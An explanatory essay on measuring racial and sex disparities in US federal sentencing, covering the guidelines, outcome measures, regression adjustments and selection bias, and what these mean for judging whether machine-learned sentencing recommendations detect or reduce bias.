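# Using machine-learned sentencing recommendations to detect or reduce bias: what measuring disparity requires

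## Sentencing, disparity and the kinds of machine recommendation

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case at which a judge sets the punishment of someone who has pleaded guilty or been convicted by a jury. Judges usually have wide discretion, and people guilty of similar crimes receive different sentences. Some of these differences reflect the facts of the case, while others depend on the defendant's race or sex, or on which judge was assigned the case. A machine-learned sentencing recommendation is a sentence, or type of sentence, that a computer model suggests based on past cases and that the judge is free to reject. Some lawyers and researchers hope that such recommendations will expose or reduce bias in sentencing. Testing whether they do either requires measuring the bias, which in turn requires knowing how a sentence comes about.

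### From charge to sentence

The US federal courts make a good example because a single agency, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, collects their sentencing documents. It receives 315,000 documents a year, and those for 2025 covered more than 66,000 new sentences, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The states run their own systems, with different rules.

Take someone who sold counterfeit pills containing fentanyl. A prosecutor first decides what to charge, and some charges carry a minimum term. If the seller carried a gun and the prosecutor charges that too, a conviction adds at least five years to any other term, as the notes to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* platform explain. The judge has no say in whether the prosecutor brings that charge.

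The next stage is the plea. In fiscal year 2025, 97.7 percent of federal cases ended in a guilty plea, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Many defendants plead under an agreement with the prosecution. The agreement may settle how the sentencing guidelines apply or specify a particular sentence, which the judge can accept or refuse.

A probation officer interviews the defendant, looks into the offense and writes a presentence report. The report covers the crime, the defendant's record and personal circumstances, and a proposed guideline calculation. According to the U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Presentence Report*, its face sheet also includes demographic data for the judge and the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The officer may attach a confidential sentencing recommendation, so a judge may already have a suggested sentence before any computer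 model is used.

To calculate the guideline range, the officer looks up the guideline for the offense and starts from its base offense level. The officer then adds levels for particular facts, such as four for knowingly marketing fentanyl as some other substance and two for keeping premises to make or sell drugs. There were 298 of these "specific offense characteristics" until the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) removed 26 that had not applied to anyone in five years. Other adjustments cover the defendant's role, any obstruction of justice, and whether the defendant accepted responsibility. The total is one of 43 offense levels, and the defendant's past record falls into one of six criminal history categories, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2023) sets out. A table gives the range in months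 for each combination of offense level and criminal history category.

At the hearing, the defendant and the lawyers for both sides can speak, as can victims in some cases. The judge resolves disputed facts, usually by deciding what is more likely than not. The judge then determines the guideline range and chooses a sentence. Afterwards the court completes a "statement of reasons", which most districts keep sealed, and sends it to the Commission with the presentence report and any plea agreement.

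### Why the guidelines exist, and what *Booker* changed

Before November 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within very wide statutory limits, and a parole commission later decided when to release the prisoner. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025), the Supreme Court has acknowledged that this discretion produced significant disparities among similar offenders. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished federal parole and created the Commission to write guidelines. The act limited the gap between the top and bottom of each guideline range to 25 percent of the bottom or six months, whichever is greater, so a range can run from 10 to 16 months or from 100 to 125. Judges had to sentence within the range, with limited exceptions.

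In *United States v. Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this system violated the Constitution because judges were raising a binding range based on facts that no jury had found beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines advisory. A judge must still calculate the range correctly and start from it, but may then go above or below it after weighing statutory factors. A sentence outside the range on those grounds is called a "variance". In the first nine months of fiscal 2025, 49.7 percent of sentences fell within the range and nearly a third were variances, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025).

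The manual also used to list approved grounds for sentencing outside the range, which it called "departures". The Commission deleted them in November 2025 because judges had come to rely on variances instead. In research on sentencing recommendations, "departure" more broadly means the difference between the sentence a judge imposed and the one that a guideline, tool or model recommended or predicted.

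In *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (2019), Michael Donohue, then a Harvard law student, pointed out that the federal sentencing guidelines are themselves algorithms, written by committees instead of in code. On that reading, federal judges have worked with a formula for almost forty years, and since *Booker* its output has been a recommendation that they can depart from.

The formula leaves out race and sex because Congress told the Commission to make the guidelines "entirely neutral" on both. Congress also told it to generally keep education, employment and family ties out of the recommended prison terms. Those limits bind the Commission but not the judge (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1*, 2025). A judge may lawfully give a shorter sentence to a defendant with a steady job. If one racial group has more steady jobs than another, this will create a gap in sentences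 between them, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the gap is legally justified.

### Disparity, discrimination and inconsistency

A disparity is any difference in sentences between groups of defendants or between judges, whatever its cause. Suppose men convicted of robbery in some county get 50 months on average and women get 38. That is a disparity of 12 months, even if the men used guns more often.

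The unwarranted part of a disparity is the part that no legally accepted reason explains. If guns account for eight months of the 12-month disparity, the remaining four may be unwarranted, but the records may also have missed a legitimate difference between the cases. Under federal law, judges are to avoid unwarranted disparities among defendants "with similar records who have been found guilty of similar conduct", but this wording doesn't specify how similar the records and conduct must be.

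A claim of discrimination is about why a person was worse off. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, as when a judge gives a Black defendant a longer sentence than a white defendant would have received in the same case. Disparate impact means using a rule that burdens a group without justification. One example is adding months to a sentence for every past arrest, including arrests that led to no conviction, in a city where police stop Black residents more often for the same behavior.

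Inconsistency means different sentences for like cases, whether or not the differences follow any group trait. For example, two judges in the same courthouse might give six months and 18 months for near-identical burglaries. Virginia scores some drug and property offenders for risk and suggests an alternative to prison for those with low scores. Depending on the judge, between 7 and 85 percent of low scorers received an alternative, according to *Assessing Risk* (2019). Some of that spread reflects the local availability of treatment programs rather than judicial temperament.

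Bias and inconsistency can come apart completely. Here are two invented courts, each with two judges, and the months each judge gives for the same burglary:

| | Judge A, white defendant | Judge A, Black defendant | Judge B, white defendant | Judge B, Black defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Court 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

In Court 1 the judges agree perfectly, but every Black defendant serves three extra months, which an analyst who compared only judges would miss. In Court 2, if the clerk assigns cases by lot, both racial groups average 12 months, but a defendant's sentence differs by a year depending on the judge. An analyst who compared only racial groups would miss that difference.

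Court 1 is consistent only from judge to judge, since it treats like cases differently by race. A court can also be fully consistent and still discriminate if all its judges apply something like the arrest rule to everyone.

### What the tools predict

People use "sentencing algorithm" for several quite different things, and the most useful way to separate them is by what they are built to predict.

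A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or reconvicted. It is based on risk factors, such as age and past convictions, that correlate with reoffending but do not necessarily cause it. The score becomes a recommendation only when someone picks a cutoff and attaches a consequence to it, such as probation for everyone below it. The score doesn't measure how much punishment the crime deserves. Donohue's main worry is that a clear number for future danger will lead judges to focus on preventing future crime at the expense of the other purposes of punishment.

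A usual-sentence model predicts the sentence itself. Its designers train it on past cases, and for a new case it returns the sentence judges have normally given in similar cases. This seems closer to what a judge wants, and it makes departures easy to interpret, since a sentence can be described as, say, eight months above the norm. But the norm reflects only what courts did before. If judges used to punish one group more harshly and the model can infer group membership from the other facts, its prediction will include the extra punishment, and a judge who repeats it will appear to have given the right sentence.

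A sentencing information system is a searchable database of past sentences. The judge decides which cases count as similar and looks up the sentences colleagues gave, for example to young men who robbed a shop with a knife and hurt nobody. New South Wales in Australia has one. According to Donohue, adoption in the United States has been limited, partly because judges and their staff had to enter the data and critics doubted that the entries were representative.

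The nearest federal equivalent is the Sentencing Commission's public platform, JSIN, which had more than 16,000 users in 2025. A user picks the guideline, the offense level and the criminal history category, plus the drug in trafficking cases, and sees how everyone in that cell was sentenced over five years. The Commission states that the averages are not its recommendation, but they are the simplest possible model of the usual sentence, and they show how much it depends on who is in the sample. By default, JSIN averages only prison terms. If five people in a cell got 20 months and five got probation, it shows 20 months; a user who turns on a filter that counts probation as zero also sees an average of 10 months.

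Carlton Fields' *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a defense lawyer's critique from 2021, raises two further objections. JSIN leaves out defendants who earned a reduction by helping prosecutors, and it includes mandatory minimum sentences, where the judge was not exercising discretion. The second objection seems stronger for studying judges, because a sentence that Congress dictated is poor evidence of what sentence judges think a case deserves.

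Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest source of machine sentencing recommendations. Their developers first train them to predict text, but anyone can describe a case to one and ask it to recommend a sentence. Commercial products are moving toward this. In November 2026, BarristerAI launched tools that help Australian lawyers find comparable cases, assess sentencing ranges and draft submissions on sentence (Lagonsin, 2026, *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers*). Judges in California have been testing an AI assistant (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*), though an assistant for judges does not necessarily propose sentences. A sentence length recommended by a language model is hard to interpret because it is neither a forecast of reoffending nor an average over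 a known set of cases. When a judge departs from it, it is therefore unclear what standard the judge has departed from.

### Most deployed tools are not machine learning

Most tools that courts use are simple point scales, many of which a clerk could work out on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal risk assessment and could identify only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, a decision aid for Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely known bail tool, uses nine factors, and its weights appear to be coefficients from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, is often described as machine learning, including by Donohue. Its maker publishes little about it, but attempts to reconstruct its formula suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. Warren, Ballard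 and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, count risk tools as AI but acknowledge that the label is disputed.

Measuring disparity raises mostly the same problems whether a recommendation comes from a point scale or a model with thousands of parameters, because both produce a number or a category for each defendant. In either case, the analyst must decide which outcome counts as the sentence and which differences between defendants can justify different sentences. The analyst must also establish whether the judge saw the recommendation and what the judge would have done without it. Machine learning does add one difficulty, because a complex model is more opaque, which makes it harder to see whether some combination of seemingly neutral facts is standing in for race.

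### The two claims

The first claim is that a recommendation can detect bias. Donohue proposed, but did not test, an assistant that would alert judges when they departed from their own past practice. It could also point out regular departures from their colleagues' practice or trends suggesting unconscious bias. This would work only if the benchmark were sound and the departures were not explained by good reasons missing from the data.

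The second claim is that a recommendation can reduce bias. This requires both a sound yardstick and judges who change their sentences in response, in the right cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The effects can also be mixed. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which judges' responses to algorithmic advice could narrow the gap between men and women while widening the gap between racial groups.

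## Measuring the gap in sentences between groups

Before comparing groups, an analyst has to turn every sentence into a number, even though judges impose different kinds of punishment. Of the 66,662 people sentenced in US federal courts in fiscal 2025, 92.3 percent received a prison term, 7.2 percent received probation and 0.4 percent only had to pay a fine, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. Researchers mostly use one of four outcomes: whether the judge imposed prison, the number of months in prison, the logarithm of that number, or the distance between the sentence and the bottom of the guideline range. The same cases can show a large gap between groups on one outcome and none on another.

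### Counting months

If probation counts as zero months, the average federal sentence in 2025 was 47 months, while the average among prison terms alone was 51. A simple product links the two:

average over all sentences = share sent to prison × average prison term

With the 2025 figures, that is 0.923 × 51 = 47.

Counting probation as zero keeps everyone in the sample, but it treats both three years of supervision and a small fine as no punishment. Researchers can instead ask people how severe they think each kind of sentence is and use the answers to place all sentences on a single scale. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant point out in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* that this uses more of the available information but makes the results depend on subjective ratings.

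Because life sentences have no length in months, the U.S. Sentencing Commission counts them as 470 months, a little over 39 years. It also caps all longer terms at 470 months. A 25-year-old with a life sentence and a 60-year-old with a 40-year term count the same in the averages. If one group receives more of the longest sentences, the cap makes the measured gap between groups smaller. The Commission has applied the cap throughout its Sourcebook only since the 2018 edition, so older averages are not always comparable with newer ones.

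The length of some short sentences is also uncertain. In 2025, judges imposed "time served", the time the person had already spent in custody, in 14,528 cases, most of them immigration cases. The Commission could not determine how long that was in 5,562 of the 14,528 cases.

### Prison first, then length

A hypothetical court sends 80 percent of its White defendants and 90 percent of its Black defendants to prison. In both groups, those who go to prison get 50 months on average.

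| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to prison | 80% | 90% | 12.5% more likely |
| Given probation | 20% | 10% | 50% less likely |
| Average prison term | 50 months | 50 months | none |
| Average over all sentences | 40 months | 45 months | 12.5% longer |

Averaging over all sentences, including probation, gives a gap of 12.5 percent, while averaging over prison terms alone gives no gap. It would also be accurate to report that Black defendants are half as likely to get probation. That sounds much worse than saying they are 12.5 percent more likely to go to prison, but both statements describe the same difference of ten people in every hundred.

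A two-part analysis reports the chance of prison, then the length of the term among those sent there. This shows where a gap arises, but the second part has a serious weakness. Whether to imprison someone and for how long are parts of the same decision, usually made by the same judge, so when an analyst looks only at prisoners, the decision being studied also determines who is in the sample.

Suppose the invented court hears 100 White and 100 Black defendants with exactly the same mix of cases. The judges imprison the defendants in the 80 most serious cases in each group. They also imprison ten Black defendants in borderline cases, for say 10 months each, while the White defendants in matching cases get probation. In the serious cases, prison terms average 50 months for White defendants and 55 for Black defendants, a 10 percent difference. But the ten short terms bring the average for all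 90 Black prisoners down to 50 months, so comparing the average prison terms of the two groups shows no gap. Adjusting for case facts helps only to the extent that researchers can tell from the records which cases were borderline.

Whether to model the type of punishment and its length separately depends on how courts decide them. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues suggest a two-stage model when the court first picks the type and then the length. When the court decides both together, they suggest a single model with probation at the bottom of the scale.

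In the federal system, probation is mainly a possibility at the bottom of the guideline table. In 2025, 56 percent of US citizens in the lowest of the table's four zones received probation alone, compared with 3.6 percent in the highest zone, which holds most citizens' cases. Among non-citizens in the lowest zone, only 5.3 percent received probation alone. Since Hispanic defendants are more often non-citizens than White defendants are, a comparison of the two groups' probation rates means little unless it accounts for citizenship.

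### What a regression coefficient means

Real courts do not hear the same mix of cases from every group. In fiscal 2025, 65.9 percent of people sentenced for robbery were Black and 54.3 percent of those sentenced for tax crimes were White, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Robbery sentences averaged 107 months and tax sentences 17. A raw gap between Black and White defendants thus partly reflects who was convicted of what. Researchers use regression to compare defendants whose recorded cases are alike, often in this form:

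log(months) = a + b × Black + c × (recorded case facts) + error

"Black" is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a White one. The coefficient b is the average gap in log months between Black and White defendants with the same recorded facts. As a percentage, the gap is *e*^b − 1, so a b of 0.046 means sentences are 4.7 percent longer for Black defendants. Individual cases can be far from this average. The gap also doesn't establish discrimination, because it can reflect relevant differences between the groups that are missing from the records.

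Analysts take the logarithm of sentence length because a few very long sentences dominate the averages. In 2025, the median federal sentence was 18 months, while the mean was 47. On a log scale, an increase from 10 months to 11 counts as much as one from 100 to 110. In plain months, the second increase counts ten times as much, so the result mostly reflects people facing long terms.

Zero has no logarithm, so the model can't include probation, which counts as zero months. A common fix is to add one month to every sentence first, but the measured gap then depends on the unit of time. If every prison term in the invented court is exactly 50 months, adding one month and taking logs turns the 12.5 percent gap into 48 percent. Recording sentences in years and adding one year gives 18 percent, while recording them in days and adding one day gives 108 percent.

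*Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that, in general, multiplying the outcome by some factor shifts the estimate by roughly the logarithm of that factor times the effect on the probability that the outcome is above zero. Going from months to days multiplies every sentence by about 30, whose logarithm is 3.4. The prison rates differ by 0.1, so the log gap grows by about 0.34. No unit is the right one, because a rise from zero to a positive number can't be expressed as a percentage.

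The choice of outcome also matters in real data. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues analyzed 72,943 recent federal drug trafficking cases, counting probation as zero months. With negative binomial regression, which models average months and accepts zeros, Black defendants' sentences were 9 percent longer than White defendants' with few controls and 6 percent longer with many. With the log of months plus one, the gaps were 15.7 and 6.4 percent, respectively, so the choice made a large difference only when the model had few controls.

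### The Commission's 2023 figures

The best-known official estimates of these gaps come from *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2023). The Commission studied more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, all with complete sentencing documents and convicted of a felony or the most serious class of misdemeanor. It analyzed all sentences together, then the choice between prison and probation, and finally the length of prison terms. It adjusted for the personal and offense characteristics it had data on.

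| Comparison | All sentences | Chance of probation | Prison terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men against White men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men against White men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |
| Hispanic women against White women | 27.8% longer | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter |
| All women against all men | 29.2% shorter | 39.6% higher | 11.3% shorter |

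Black women were 11.2 percent less likely than White women to get probation, but the two groups' prison terms did not differ significantly.

Hispanic women fare much worse than White women across all sentences, but somewhat better among prisoners. The selection in the invented court could produce this reversal. If judges imprison Hispanic women in borderline cases where White women get probation, the extra short terms lower Hispanic women's average prison term. For the same reason, the 4.7 percent gap for Black men may be too low.

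The Commission concluded that most of the difference arises in the choice between prison and probation. That seems right, but the 13.4 percent figure is hard to take literally because probation is rare. In the study, 94 percent of people went to prison. Suppose 10 percent of White men got probation. If Black men's chance of probation was 23.4 percent lower, 7.7 percent of them would get it, and they would go to prison 2.6 percent more often than White men. With prison terms also 4.7 percent longer, their average sentence would be 7.4 percent longer. For the difference to be 13.4 percent, about a quarter of White men would have to get probation.

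The figures come from separate analyses, so they need not multiply out exactly. But a mismatch this large suggests a log-type scale on which moving from probation to prison makes a large difference. If so, the 13.4 percent is closer to an index of severity than to a percentage of months.

The Commission also split the prison terms by length. Black men's terms were 6.8 percent longer than White men's among sentences of up to 18 months, 1.3 percent longer between 18 months and five years, and about 1 percent shorter above five years. These bands again select on the outcome, so the pattern does not establish that judges treat the groups differently mainly in minor cases. A judge who gives a Black defendant 20 months where a White defendant would have got 17 moves the case into the second band, where a term that short lowers the Black average. Bands based on the guideline range would avoid this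 particular problem.

When it released the study, the U.S. Sentencing Commission acknowledged that it lacked data on decisions by police and prosecutors, and on some relevant facts about the defendants. The percentages are disparities adjusted only for the factors the Commission had data on, so it is unclear how much of them is unwarranted.

### From 19.1 percent to 13.4

In its previous report, published in 2017, the Commission put the gap between Black and White men at 19.1 percent for fiscal years 2012 to 2016. The newer estimate is nearly a third lower, but the Commission changed its methods and added newly available data between the two reports, so some or all of the drop may come from the new model. Measuring the trend would require running the same model on both periods.

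The trend in a sentencing gap can depend on whether a study measures the decision to imprison or the length of the sentence. In *Racial Disparity in the Wake of the Booker/Fanfan Decision*, Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011) reanalyzed an earlier Commission study of the years around *Booker*, the ruling that made the guidelines advisory. They found that the gap for Black men had grown in decisions to imprison but not in the length of prison terms. *The Only Thing Constant is Change*, an analysis of 22 years of federal data, shows nearly the reverse pattern. Black and Hispanic disadvantages in the prison decision stayed largely stable, while those in sentence length narrowed and later widened again.

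In the Federal Defenders' *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), lawyers who represent federal defendants objected to the claim that disparity had grown since *Booker*, pointing out that the raw gap between Black and White average sentences had fallen considerably. They were arguing against a return to binding guidelines, but their observation is compatible with the Commission's figures. The raw gap narrowed when Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine, which had fallen mostly on Black defendants. A regression that adjusts for the penalty each defendant faced does not show that improvement.

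As of July 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's list of demographic publications includes no newer edition, so the Commission's latest adjusted estimates stop at fiscal 2021.

### The guideline range as a control

Many studies, including the Commission's 2017 model, adjust for the "presumptive sentence", which is the higher of the mandatory minimum and the bottom of the guideline range. Other analysts use the sentence's distance from the bottom of the guideline range as the outcome.

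Suppose a White defendant whose range starts at 40 months gets 36, and a Black defendant whose range starts at 50 gets 45. The sentences differ by nine months. The Black defendant did slightly better in months below the minimum, with five instead of four. Both got 10 percent off the minimum, so there is no gap in percentage terms.

Both methods assume that the range fairly describes the case, which requires that the rules behind it are justified and that prosecutors, probation officers and judges applied them evenly. If so, an analyst who ignored the range would mistake a difference in crimes for a difference in treatment. But if the rules are unjustified or were applied unevenly, adjusting for the range removes part of the disparity the analyst is trying to measure.

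The gun charge adds at least five years to a sentence. In a 2004 Commission report cited by the Federal Defenders, Black defendants made up 48 percent of those eligible for this extra penalty but 64 percent of those who received it. Suppose two drug sellers both carried guns, and a prosecutor brings the gun charge only against the Black seller. If the judge then sentences both at the minimum, the Black seller serves five more years, but a regression that controls for the presumptive sentence shows no gap. Starr and Rehavi (2013) argue in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* that the presumptive sentence is itself a product of charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding, so a study that controls for it leaves out any disparity that arises at those stages.

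The Federal Defenders had two further objections to the 2017 model. First, it used a yes-or-no variable for whether a mandatory minimum applied. That variable makes the same correction whether the minimum is just below the guideline range, where it limits how far the judge can go down, or so far below that it hardly matters. Second, the model adjusted for whether the defendant got a sentence below the range, which is often the judge's own choice and so part of what the study was supposed to measure. In the same report, the Commission found that Black men were 21.2 percent less likely than White men to get a reduction that the government had not sponsored. Adjusting for whether a defendant got such a reduction treats that difference as legitimate.

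The Defenders put more of the blame on prosecutors. Between 2012 and 2016, judges went below the range on their own initiative for 26.6 percent of White men and 22.5 percent of Black men. Prosecutors sponsored reductions unrelated to cooperation for 13.8 percent of White men and 8.4 percent of Black men, which is a wider gap. But these are raw rates, and the share of defendants with good grounds for a reduction may have differed between the two groups.

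Instead of the presumptive sentence, some researchers adjust for the base offense level, which is set before any changes for particular facts. The measured gap then includes more of the effect of earlier decisions, but it also includes real differences between cases, such as whether the defendant ran the drug operation or carried one package.

For Hispanic defendants, the choice of controls determines whether their sentences appear harsher or more lenient than those of White defendants. Holmes and Feldmeyer (2024), in *Modeling Matters*, compared the two approaches on federal data from 2018 to 2020. Hispanic defendants fared better than White defendants when the model adjusted for the base offense level, but worse when it adjusted for the presumptive sentence. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues found a similar reversal in their drug cases. Hispanic defendants' sentences were 11 percent shorter than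 White defendants' in the sparse model, but 5 percent longer once the model included the final offense level, criminal history and other controls that officials' discretion can shape. The gap for Black defendants had the same direction in both models, so it is the more dependable finding.

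## Deciding which case differences to adjust for

The choice of adjustments can reverse the apparent direction of a gap, as it does for Hispanic defendants in the federal data, so an analyst needs a reason for each one. The analyst needs to decide whether each factor may legitimately affect the sentence and whether race has already influenced that factor.

### Leaving out a legitimate factor

Omitted-variable bias is the error that comes from failing to adjust for a legitimate factor that differs between groups. Suppose judges in some county add 20 months to any robbery sentence if the victim was injured, and the records don't mention injuries. If 30 percent of men's robberies and 15 percent of women's caused an injury, men's sentences will average three months longer for that reason alone. In a simple case like this one:

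bias = effect of the missing factor × difference in how common it is

Here the bias is 20 × 0.15 = 3 months. It can also hide a real difference in treatment. If women's robberies instead caused more injuries, and judges gave men three extra months in otherwise identical cases, the two effects would cancel and the regression would show no gap.

A court could start recording injuries. A defendant's role is harder to capture, since the organizer of a drug conspiracy and the courier who carried one package may be convicted of the same crime involving the same quantity. Remorse is harder still, because the judge watches the defendant speak at the hearing, while the file contains at most a reduction for accepting responsibility, which is a crude substitute when almost everyone pleads guilty. Judges could be asked to rate remorse, but their ratings could be biased. If a judge more often reads a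 reserved manner as coldness when the defendant is Black, the rating will contain that bias, and adjusting for the rating will make the bias look like a legitimate difference between cases.

### Adjusting for a factor that should not count

Researchers who worry about leaving out a relevant factor often adjust for every factor they have, which is called "kitchen sink" regression. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that this suits claims of disparate treatment but is a poor way to test for disparate impact. They explain why with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established the disparate impact doctrine. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance,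 so the burden on Black employees was unjustified.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, imagined testing such an employer with a regression. If the diploma requirement excludes Black applicants, the racial gap in hiring should shrink when the analyst adjusts for whether each applicant has a diploma, because the adjustment compares only people with the same education. The smaller gap is no defense of the employer, because the plaintiffs are challenging the diploma requirement itself. Ayres called the error of adjusting for the challenged practice included-variable bias.

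The same thing can happen at sentencing. Suppose judges add one month for every past arrest that led to no conviction, and Black defendants average three such arrests while White defendants average one. Black defendants' sentences will be two months longer on average. A regression that adjusts for these arrests will show no gap. This correctly indicates that judges applied the arrest rule evenly, but it is not evidence that the rule is justified.

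People often disagree about whether a factor is legitimate. A defendant's ZIP code is closely tied to race because of residential segregation, which is a reason to leave it out. But it may also determine whether a treatment program is nearby, which matters to a judge considering probation. Ayres proposed a compromise in which the analyst includes every factor but caps each coefficient at a level that someone can justify. If a court could justify only a quarter of a month per arrest, the arrests would account for half a month of the two-month gap and leave 1.5 months unexplained. Jung and colleagues object that such caps are hard to set and defend. They propose risk-adjusted regression, which adjusts for each factor only to the extent that it helps predict risk.

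### Adjusting for something race has already affected

Most people would agree that the charge should affect the sentence. But a prosecutor chooses the charge, and that choice may itself depend on the defendant's race. If it does, adjusting for the charge when estimating the effect of race on sentences means adjusting for a consequence of the cause being studied. Statisticians call that cause the "treatment" and this error post-treatment bias.

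Suppose Black and White defendants engaged in the same conduct. Prosecutors file a charge with a mandatory minimum against 60 percent of the Black defendants and 40 percent of the White defendants. Everyone with that charge gets 60 months, and everyone without it gets 24.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the mandatory-minimum charge | 60% | 40% |
| Sentence with the charge | 60 months | 60 months |
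| Sentence without it | 24 months | 24 months |
| Average sentence | 45.6 months | 38.4 months |

The averages differ by 7.2 months because the charging rates differ by 20 percentage points and the charge adds 36 months (0.20 × 36 = 7.2). Adjusting for the charge reduces the gap to zero, since defendants with the same charge get the same sentence whatever their race.

Zero is the right figure for the judges' share of the disparity, because they had no say in the charge, could not go below the minimum, and treated the defendants without the charge alike. Replacing them with judges who didn't know anyone's race would not change the sentences. But zero is too low for the system as a whole, since Black defendants serve 7.2 more months on average. The charge can't justify that gap because the defendants did the same things, and only a change in charging would reduce it. A usual-sentence model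 that takes the charge as an input would not reveal the gap either, because it would predict 60 or 24 months and no judge would depart from its prediction.

In real courts, where conduct varies, finding no gap after adjusting for the charge does not necessarily show that the judges are unbiased either. Suppose prosecutors file the severe charge against Black defendants in less serious cases than they do against White defendants. Among defendants facing that charge, the Black defendants' conduct will then be less serious on average. A judge who gives both groups the same sentence above the minimum is punishing the Black defendants more harshly relative to what they did.

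*Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* shows that the disparity measured at sentencing reveals little about the disparity across the whole process. The Sentencing Commission estimated that between late 2007 and 2011 Black men received sentences 19.5 percent longer than White men did, after adjusting for the guideline sentence and other factors. The article describes three possible scenarios for what happened before sentencing. All three are compatible with that figure, but multiplying the disparities at each stage gives a very different total in each scenario.

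| Guideline sentence for the same conduct and record | Total gap after the judge's decision |
|---|---|
| 19.5% higher for White men | None |
| 30% higher for White men | Black men's sentences 8% shorter |
| 30% higher for Black men | Black men's sentences 55% longer |

In the first case the judges are undoing a disparity that prosecutors created, and in the last they are adding to one. The choice of adjustments also affected the apparent trend. Under the Commission's method, the gap among otherwise similar defendants grew from 5.5 to 23.3 percent between 2003 and 2009. Starr and Rehavi measured it from arrest onward and found no growth.

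Plea offers raise the same problem as charges. Suppose two people commit the same fraud, and a prosecutor offers only the White defendant a deal in which both sides agree to a low figure for the victims' losses. The deal lowers that defendant's guideline range, and an analyst who adjusts for the range will treat the two frauds as different. Bargaining over facts matters because charges seldom change. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) followed federal cases from arrest and found that the main charge was the same at the end as at the start about 85 percent of the time. Negotiations often concerned the facts and the recommended sentence instead. A severe first charge can also push a defendant into a worse deal even if the prosecutor later drops it, so the final charge is an incomplete record of what the prosecutor did.

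Criminal record is the hardest of these factors to classify. Courts have an accepted reason to punish repeat offenders more, but a record depends on policing as well as behavior. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five of one group's offenses and one in ten of another's. A person with two arrests will then have committed about 10 offenses if they are in the first group and about 20 if they are in the second, but matching on arrests treats the two people as equals.

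Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this matters for risk scores. They used the arrest records of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, to calculate each person's score on four tools, most of them designed for bail decisions. Among people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, Black people's scores were higher than White people's by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the scale, depending on the tool. Zilka and colleagues then used national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate how many offenses had led to no arrest, and distributed these simulated offenses across the sample. When they matched people on this estimated offending instead of arrest history, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent of the scale.

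Those figures depend on applying national arrest rates to a single county, and they concern scores, not sentences, but they do show that matching on arrests can hide most of a gap. A sentencing study may still need to account for the defendant's record, because a judge can lawfully increase a sentence only for proven crimes, not for crimes that a survey suggests people like the defendant commit. The analyst should adjust for convictions when asking whether judges treat people with the same convictions alike. But that adjustment removes part of the effect being measured when the question is how much the whole process, including policing, adds to Black defendants' sentences.

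### Studying only the people who reached sentencing

Even with the right adjustments, a study can reach the wrong conclusion because of which people it includes. Most sentencing data cover only people who were convicted, after prosecutors have already dropped some cases. Suppose police arrest 100 Black and 100 White people, and half of each group's cases are serious. Prosecutors drop 10 of the minor cases against Black defendants and 30 of those against White defendants. Judges then give everyone 50 months for a serious case and 10 for a minor one.

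| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cases sentenced | 40 | 20 |
| Serious cases sentenced | 50 | 50 |
| Average among people sentenced | 32.2 months | 38.6 months |
| Average among everyone arrested | 29 months | 27 months |

The prosecutors' leniency toward White defendants has removed many of those defendants' short sentences from the sample, so an analyst who sees only the sentenced cases would wrongly conclude that Black defendants get shorter sentences. Adjusting for seriousness would fix this if the records measured it well, but the differences that lead prosecutors to drop a case often go unrecorded.

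The same bias arises one stage later when a study of sentence length leaves out people who got probation. *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (Starr, 2012) addresses this by analyzing all sentences together, counting those without prison as zero. Measured this way, men's sentences were on average 63 percent longer than women's after adjusting for the recorded characteristics.

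Some datasets select people at both stages. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a platform that helps defendants bring claims under California's Racial Justice Act. The platform uses 95,000 state prison records, which leave out charges that ended without a conviction, misdemeanors, and sentences other than prison.

### Following cases from arrest to sentence

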